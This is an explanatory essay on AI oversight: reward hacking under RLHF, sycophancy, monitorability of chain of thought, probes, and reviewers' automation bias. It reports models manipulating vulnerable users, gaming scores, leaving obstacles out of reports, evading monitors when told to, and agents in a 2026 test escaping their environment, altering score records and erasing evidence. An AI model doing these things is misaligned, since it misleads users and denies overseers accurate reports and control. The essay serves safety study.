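Suppose a reward model approves 70% of well-argued answers, whether they are right or wrong. A policy that gives well-argued answers does not raise its approval rate by being right more often. Now suppose the reward model has access to the passage and approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A policy that goes from 50% to 72% correct then raises its approval rate from 60% to 69%.

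Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward. They switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts, gave both models the whole passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Missing text does not explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the reward hacking had already disappeared even with the passages cut, and that the original result was fragile. But they define reward hacking as requiring a fall in accuracy. A model that earned more reward while still guessing would not count, though it would show the gap between approval and correctness that Wen and colleagues were looking for.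 The rerun shows that the training can improve accuracy, but because it had no human evaluators, it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result.

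In a reply published with the re-examination, the original researchers say they left the passage out deliberately, to simulate judges who have no time to check a long text. They point out that they never explicitly rewarded deception, and that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. A reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers cited it on that basis. The objection is fair, because the original paper never mentions that the reward models lacked the passage, whereas the people it studied could at least look at the text.

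The human measurements are still valid, since these evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained. They show what can happen when the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model has little chance of answering correctly. Ordinary RLHF may come close to those conditions on the hardest tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how often. It also tested small models and evaluators who had little time. A more capable model could answer correctly more often or argue better for wrong answers. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the invented quotations.

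### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger. They write that deployed systems have already learned to mislead people, which they attribute to training on users' ratings. Users rate answers about their own work, arguments and health, so they may rate an answer higher if it takes their side, whereas paid annotators usually follow instructions and have little personal interest in the answer.

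Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that raters reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined existing preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. However, Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive people in their tests with human judges, so those tests do not show that ordinary training makes models better at misleading people.

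*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) measured how sycophancy affects users. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Because the researchers controlled how sycophantic the answers were, the study shows that people reward sycophancy but doesn't test what training on their ratings would produce.

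*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ratings from users played by language models. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rated such behaviour well. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

A model can learn to manipulate vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. Manipulating everyone lowers the average rating by 0.48, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2% raises it by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but no other ratings fall to offset it, and a developer who looks at average behaviour will hardly notice the change. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another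 model to filter out bad examples. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiments are better evidence of what models can learn from this incentive than of how fast they would learn it in a real product.

In a related case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

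OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because it had the same weakness as the ratings used in training. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes, so the case is weaker evidence about cause than the experiments, though it involved real users on a very large scale.

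### Misleading people without meaning to

None of this shows that a model intended to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the effect they measured "unintended sophistry", but "unintended" means that the developers didn't intend it. Their experiment provides little evidence of what the model was trying to do. To deceive someone on purpose, a model would need some understanding that its answer was false, or at least that it was giving a false impression. The model in the question-answering task rarely had enough of the passage to know which answer was right.

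Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. The same kind of probe worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model trained by RLHF. That model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or it may have represented them that way in a form the probe could not find.

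Better evidence of intention would come from a model that gives the right answer when nothing is at stake but argues for a wrong one when an evaluator's approval depends on it. The models that singled out vulnerable users come closer to this, since they adapted to each user. But training can teach a model to respond differently to different cues without giving it a plan to deceive anyone. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) likewise says that "reward hacking" describes an outcome and does not imply a humanlike intention to cheat.

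A habit of flattering people will probably appear in situations like those where it earned approval, but a model that pursues approval as a goal could find new ways to get it in situations that training never covered.

### Do models come to want high scores?

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that current training pushes models towards such a goal. The summary introducing the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin describes models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. A month earlier, he said that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

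The argument, as MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports it, starts with developers keeping the models that learn to maximise their score. Suppose the scoring is right on 99 tasks out of 100. A model that tries to do what people want and a model that tries to score well get the same score on those 99. On the last task, only the second exploits the error, so training slightly favours it.

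Christiano also argues that penalties can make cheating more careful instead of stopping it. Suppose a model scores 1 for apparent success and −1 if it is caught cheating, and honest work on a hard task succeeds half the time, so it averages 0.5. Crude cheating that the developer catches 80% of the time averages −0.6, so training removes it. Careful cheating that the developer catches 10% of the time averages 0.8, so training favours it over honest work. The developer would have to catch at least 25% of careful cheating for honest work to score as well. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how much cheating escapes detection, which a developer usually can't measure. In Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, compares the problem to whack-a-mole, with a more sophisticated trick appearing after each correction.

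Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and reached the computers running their own evaluation. According to MeteoWeb, they altered records to improve their scores, and many erased evidence of what they had done. This fits his account well, but an automatic scorer graded the agents, so the incident is evidence about models pursuing scores and only indirectly about models seeking human approval.

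A smaller experiment isolates the effect of reward more clearly. The company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that after ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models opened it almost every time.

Selecting a model for high scores does not by itself make high scores its goal, though. The model might learn many separate habits that score well, or it might care about the tasks and cheat only where training taught it to. In August 2026 Anthropic tested how far such cheating spreads by training a version of its Claude model on the most exploitable tasks it could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated readily on other graded tasks but, like the ordinary model, still refused to help with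 a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

This result supports part of Christiano's argument and counts against another part. As he fears, the model would abandon its usual standards for a grade, but it did so only when it had reason to think someone was grading it. That limit may give little protection in a chatbot trained on users' ratings, since any conversation could be graded. Exame adds that Anthropic designed the training to bring out this behaviour, so the study does not show how common it is in models people normally use.

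Even a model that wants high scores might not try to take control from people. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a model facing a hard enough task would do best to take over the grading, but he lists ways this could end less badly. The model might stop once it had its reward or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was talking about something closer to 10% within a year. He offers no formal model behind these estimates and calls any number a subjective opinion.

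He describes the available fixes as "promising but partial". A recent one, from Goodfire, uses probes to reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself. The company says this sharply reduces cheating and can make models less prone to telling users what they want to hear. Booth notes that the tests so far have used models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and that the method covers only concepts that researchers can already find inside a model.

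## What must a model reveal for a person to judge its decisions?

A correct answer to a mathematics puzzle looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from a forbidden file. Refund software passes the same tests with or without its safeguard. To judge such work, a person needs facts that were available to the model while it worked but are missing from the finished output, such as which files it opened and what it deleted.

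Rejecting everything an overseer doesn't understand would rule out some good work, because a model can find that a design performs well long before anyone can explain why. It also wouldn't stop the refund software, since the engineer who reads the summary thinks she understands the change.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why it may be hard to train a model to supply the missing facts. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A person watching the video would still see a diamond, but the system may represent the theft internally because that helps it predict the video. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report what it represents.

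Suppose developers use cases labelled by people to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions in plain language. One kind of reporter, the direct translator, gives the answer that the system represents. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the available evidence and gives that answer.

The refund agent shows why labels may not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 of its runs by answering whether the new code still prevents double payments. They are right about 9,980 runs. In the other 20, they answered yes because they didn't notice that the agent had removed the safeguard. The direct translator matches 99.8% of these labels and the human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. With 100,000 such labels, the translator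 would fail to match 200, and training would favour the simulator even more strongly. If the developer threw out every run that might have fooled the labellers, both reporters would match every remaining label, and the outcome would depend on which one training finds more easily.

An expert who spends a week on each run could supply better labels. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates hurried labellers, but not one that imitates the expert, who will miss things too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring simpler or faster reporters, but for each method they examined, they could describe a situation in which training would still produce the human simulator. These worst-case arguments don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator, but they give overseers a reason to compare a model's answers about itself with other evidence.

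### Actions and explanations

*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often have a second AI model, called a monitor, review this evidence first. The monitor can block an action or alert a person.

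The most basic evidence is the record of what the model did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. For the refund software, this record includes the deletion missing from the summary. The record doesn't depend on the model's honesty, as long as the model can't alter it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hid evidence of their actions, so developers have to keep the record where agents can't reach it. To test a monitor, researchers can have a model take a known bad action and count how often the monitor detects it.

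The institute's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), examines the weaknesses of each kind of evidence, drawing on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. Jordan Taylor's summary of the report describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but isn't sufficient by itself. The log of a deleted safeguard, for example, would look the same whether the deletion was a slip, a misunderstanding or a deliberate shortcut.

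The model's explanation might settle which it was, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. Researchers can test this by changing the condition the model gave as its reason and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose an agent says it rewrote a function because the old one was slow. Researchers can give it the same task with a fast version of the function. If it still rewrites the function, speed was not its only reason, and may not have been a reason at all. Comparing the explanation with the action record can also help, but it catches only omissions, not false accounts of motive.

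In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An engineer who relied on those reports would miss some of the problems the model ran into. Reviewers can also misuse a faithful explanation, for example by trusting the work more just because it comes with an explanation.

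Developers can train models to be more forthcoming, for instance by rewarding them for confessing to shortcuts. According to Taylor, most of this training is at an early stage, though many of the experts thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. The experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. The reporter problem also applies here, because developers can check a confession only when they can find out what the model did.

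### Training models to write answers that others can check

A person can sometimes judge a model's answer without knowing how the model reached it. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid if each step follows, no matter who wrote it or why. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check.

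The researchers use primary-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict which are correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. Training on the sneaky solutions helps the verifier detect errors it previously missed, so the helpful prover can no longer rely on writing that merely sounds convincing.

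As training went on, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The legible model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone, though that model's solutions were harder to judge.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer accepts and how many are sent back. Suppose the more accurate model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer misses 40% of its errors. The reviewer then accepts a wrong answer on 8% of problems. If the legible model is right 70% of the time but the reviewer misses 20% of its errors, the reviewer accepts a wrong answer on 6% of problems. The reviewer also sends back 24% of the answers instead of 12%, so the extra safety takes more time.

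The method suits mathematics because a written solution can contain everything needed to check it. A clear summary of the refund software, however, could leave out the safeguard. The training also used known answers, which developers often lack for the tasks they most need help checking.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps can contain facts that are absent from both the action record and the final explanation. The British institute ran simulated cybersecurity tests in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026), the model's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the scope and continued anyway. Someone who saw only the actions could have put them down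 to a misunderstanding. However, these attacks became much rarer when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so ambiguity probably played some part.

Reading a model's chain of thought works partly because the model needs that text to solve hard problems. It uses the text to keep track of intermediate results, much as a person uses scratch paper. It can solve easier problems without writing anything useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safety methods, but warns that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

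The written reasoning can also be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Researchers can test this by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning affects the answer, but it may still omit other influences.

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, perhaps by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the monitor can identify which method the model used. An outcome-property test checks whether the reasoning reveals something about the result, such as whether the model completed a secret harmful task alongside its assigned task.

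*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with better monitorability, though it would cost more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved detection.

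Such figures depend on knowing which runs contained misbehaviour. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that outcome-property tests often decide this with rough rules that mislabel some runs. If a test has 100 runs with real misbehaviour and 900 without, and the rule wrongly marks 5% of the harmless runs as bad, a perfect monitor would flag the 100 real cases but appear to miss 45 others. Its measured detection rate would be only 69%.

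Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out the parts that would worry a monitor. Yet process supervision, in which developers reward good steps as well as good answers, may improve safety in other ways. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this conflict and leaves open whether the benefits could justify weaker monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so they remain an independent check.

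### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

A model that could control what appears in its chain of thought could hide its reasons without changing its behavior. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* reported that the models it tested struggled to control their reasoning, even when told that it was being monitored. Control increased with model size and decreased with longer reasoning.

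OpenAI later ran more than 13,000 such tasks on Astra. Financial Express reports that, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra changed its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

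When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it stated that the model's monitorability had fallen. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It could avoid detection when researchers had it deliberately underperform in evaluations, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

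Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows much more about whether Astra can do so when asked than about how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Fewer flags from a monitor could mean better behaviour, worse detection or some of both. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second model gets half as many flags even when it misbehaves just as often. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider such an absence together with the limits of monitoring.

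The next models did not reverse the trend. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, but notes that monitors could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

The institute reached a similar conclusion from tests of several properties. In May it had identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken, relying mostly on expert judgement. That month, Jordan Taylor said that in his personal view overseers could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, but he warned that they might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what was coming. The institute then tracked some of the relevant properties in models before their release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI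 Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Changes in model design could remove written reasoning more completely. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text.

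Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that companies publish independently verified figures for "opaque serial depth", roughly how many steps of reasoning a model can take in sequence without writing anything a person can read. The figures would also cover unreleased prototypes, and evaluators could verify them by interviewing staff, without seeing the designs. If the figures rose, overseers would know that models could do more reasoning unseen, but not whether they used it for anything harmful.

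Written reasoning therefore gives useful evidence today, but it depends on limits to models' abilities that may disappear. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues argued that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on a system being unable to think of a particular strategy.

### Looking inside the model

Overseers could also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. These might show that the refund agent represented the deleted step as a safeguard, even if it never wrote the word. The usual tool is a probe, like the one Wen and colleagues used, which learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in the activations.

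A probe that predicts correctly on new examples has found information in the model, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers can alter the pattern the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If weakening the supposed "safeguard" pattern makes the agent delete safeguards more often, the pattern probably affects how the agent treats them. If nothing changes, the probe may have found something that merely accompanies safeguards, such as the names programmers give them.

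The reporter problem arises again when people supply the labels. A probe trained on the 10,000 labelled refund runs might find the agent's representation of whether the safeguard is present, or its representation of whether a person would think so. Researchers can avoid this in experiments by planting the flaw themselves, but planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Wen and colleagues' probe worked on planted flaws but was of little use on the model trained by RLHF.

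According to Taylor's summary, developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but advanced methods remain experimental and are not ready to make up for losses elsewhere. Further training may also change how a model represents a concept, so a probe that once worked could fail without warning. If developers reward a model for what a probe detects, as Goodfire did to discourage cheating, the model may learn to satisfy the probe. They would then need other evidence to check whether the cheating had stopped.

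### Training a second model to investigate

All these sources require someone to decide what to look for and how to test it. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, has proposed training a model to do much of this work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) is a research plan for an assistant that would answer questions about another model, such as whether that model treats users differently once it has inferred who they are.

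The assistant would turn each question into a computer program that experiments on the model. Steinhardt's example program checks whether a model deliberately underperforms when someone is testing it. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and has the model do each one twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. A separate AI judge rates each answer's skill from 0 to 10, and the result is positive if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant would learn to predict which kinds of task give a positive result, and a person could run the program to confirm its prediction.

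Transluce plans to train the assistant on the results of a very large number of such programs. These programs may also alter the model's activations or train it further. The assistant would then practise harder questions with verifiable rewards and learn to answer in ordinary language. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program supplies the correct answer. This would avoid part of the reporter problem, since the assistant would learn to predict experimental results instead of people's beliefs.

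But a program's result is only right about what the program tests. Suppose a model could score 8 on a set of tasks but recognises them as a test even without the label. It might score 5 with and without the label, and the program would find no difference. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra. The AI judge's ratings could also be wrong.

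Searching through many experiments also creates false alarms. If ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, a model that never underperforms on purpose would still produce a gap above 1.5 about 1% of the time. An assistant that searched 1,000 kinds of task could find around nine that look suspicious by chance. Running the program again on new tasks would eliminate nearly all of them.

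Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that any well-defined question about oversight can take this form. It is most plausible for questions about behaviour that an experiment can produce. To test whether a model has an objective it wouldn't report, a researcher must first decide what result would count as evidence, and a model that behaves well in every experiment could still have such an objective.

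## How well can people use that information, and where should their attention go?

A full record of the agent's work would have shown the engineer that the refund safeguard was gone. But she would still have had to notice the deletion among forty changed files and question a summary that gave no sign of a problem. Experiments on reviewers suggest that people often fail at this, even when they have time and have been told that the system makes mistakes.

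### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could check a model's answers on subjects they didn't know. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

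GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. Participants scored 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that chance could explain. About 16 hours of research per person produced no improvement over deferring to the model.

People may have caught some of GPT-4's errors and still received these scores. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Someone who rejected five of those wrong answers and six correct ones would score 35 out of 48, or 73%. Because each question has two possible answers, overruling the model raises a person's score only if they are right more than half the time when they do so.

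Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they had become surer of the answer because they had found nothing against it.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident, and their research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, they should be 94% confident. But if the research would expose only 20% of wrong answers, they should be just 79% confident. Non-experts reading about surgery for 20 minutes are probably closer to the second case, and GPT-4's guidance didn't help much. When GPT-4 had the wrong answer, experts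 judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight had seemed more encouraging, because people who talked to a model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined its transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages than people who got the wrong one (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Hard questions may take longer to discuss, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers would score 79% this way if the model is right on 70% of the rest. They would outscore the model without ever finding a flaw in its reasoning, but would have no advantage on questions too hard for them.

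The new experiment used non-experts, a model from 2023 and one simple form of help, so it doesn't show that better methods would fail. It does set a standard for them, which is that people should do better using them than by deferring to the model.

### Missing faults that nothing points to

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, following bad advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag. Both errors predate chatbots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

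*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the engineer's situation. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python wrote small programs with the help of a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

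Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. Many of those who missed a defect ran checks that were too generic to expose it.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is imprecise.

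In real use, an agent may complete hundreds of tasks correctly between failures. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled sets of images that differed in how many contained the target. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

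Adding reviewers does not fix this. A majority vote of seven independent reviewers misses only 13% of faults if each reviewer misses 30%, but it misses 61% if each misses 55%, because most of the group is then likely to miss the same fault. The experiments also found this reversal, with pooled judgements generally reducing errors but not misses at 10% prevalence. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AISI, lists the problem as unsolved for people who audit AI agents, since nearly everything they see will be fine.

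Human reviewers are poor at finding planted errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine. Short training courses helped only modestly.

### Reviewers who start from the agent's account

An agent usually hands over its work with a description of what it did and why. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, researchers at Oxford and SaferAI identified this as a weakness in how leading AI companies review code. The reviewer reads the agent's stated intention first and tends to judge the code by it, so the review is less independent than it looks. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become the standard for what looks normal. If the agent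 regularly omits a safeguard, its tests will not check for it either.

The researchers worked from the companies' public documents and did not observe reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study with more direct evidence. In that study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

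### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the task and follow what the machine is doing, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. An engineer who spends all day reviewing code written by an agent writes less herself, and may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to judge the agent's code.

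They add that weak oversight could feed back into training. If a company trains its next agent on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which reviewers tend to scrutinize even less.

Their paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. It cites studies that found loss of skill and weaker critical thinking after sustained use of AI, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Supporting the argument would require tracking, over months, how many errors people catch when they oversee agents, which these studies mostly don't do. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents was not linked to finding defects. That is weak evidence against a large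 effect, because the sample was small and frequent users may differ from others in many ways. A loss of skill is therefore plausible, but nobody has established how large it is.

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations would be worth adopting even if skills did not decline. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's. Agents could group related changes into a single review and stop for explicit verification before a consequential action. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning approval decisions to people who benefit from approval. The evidence is strongest for having reviewers record their view first, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures together, and they acknowledge that people may dislike tools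 that make them think harder.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. If an engineer reviews 1,000 changes and only two are faulty, her employer can learn almost nothing from her record about how many faults she misses. If her employer plants 20 more faults and she misses eight of them, it can estimate that she misses about 40%, as long as the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Planting errors also makes faults less rare, which might keep her more alert. But such tests monitor employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge performance.

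### Giving people evidence instead of verdicts

Rater assistance means giving a human rater help from an AI, such as a critique or a list of sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied it for fact-checking. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which people had carefully labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Its AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

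The researchers ran this rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Different groups of people checked these sentences while seeing different parts of the AI's output.

Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, but did not change significantly when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the AI was right, but people did significantly worse than with no help when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and warning people that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent the losses.

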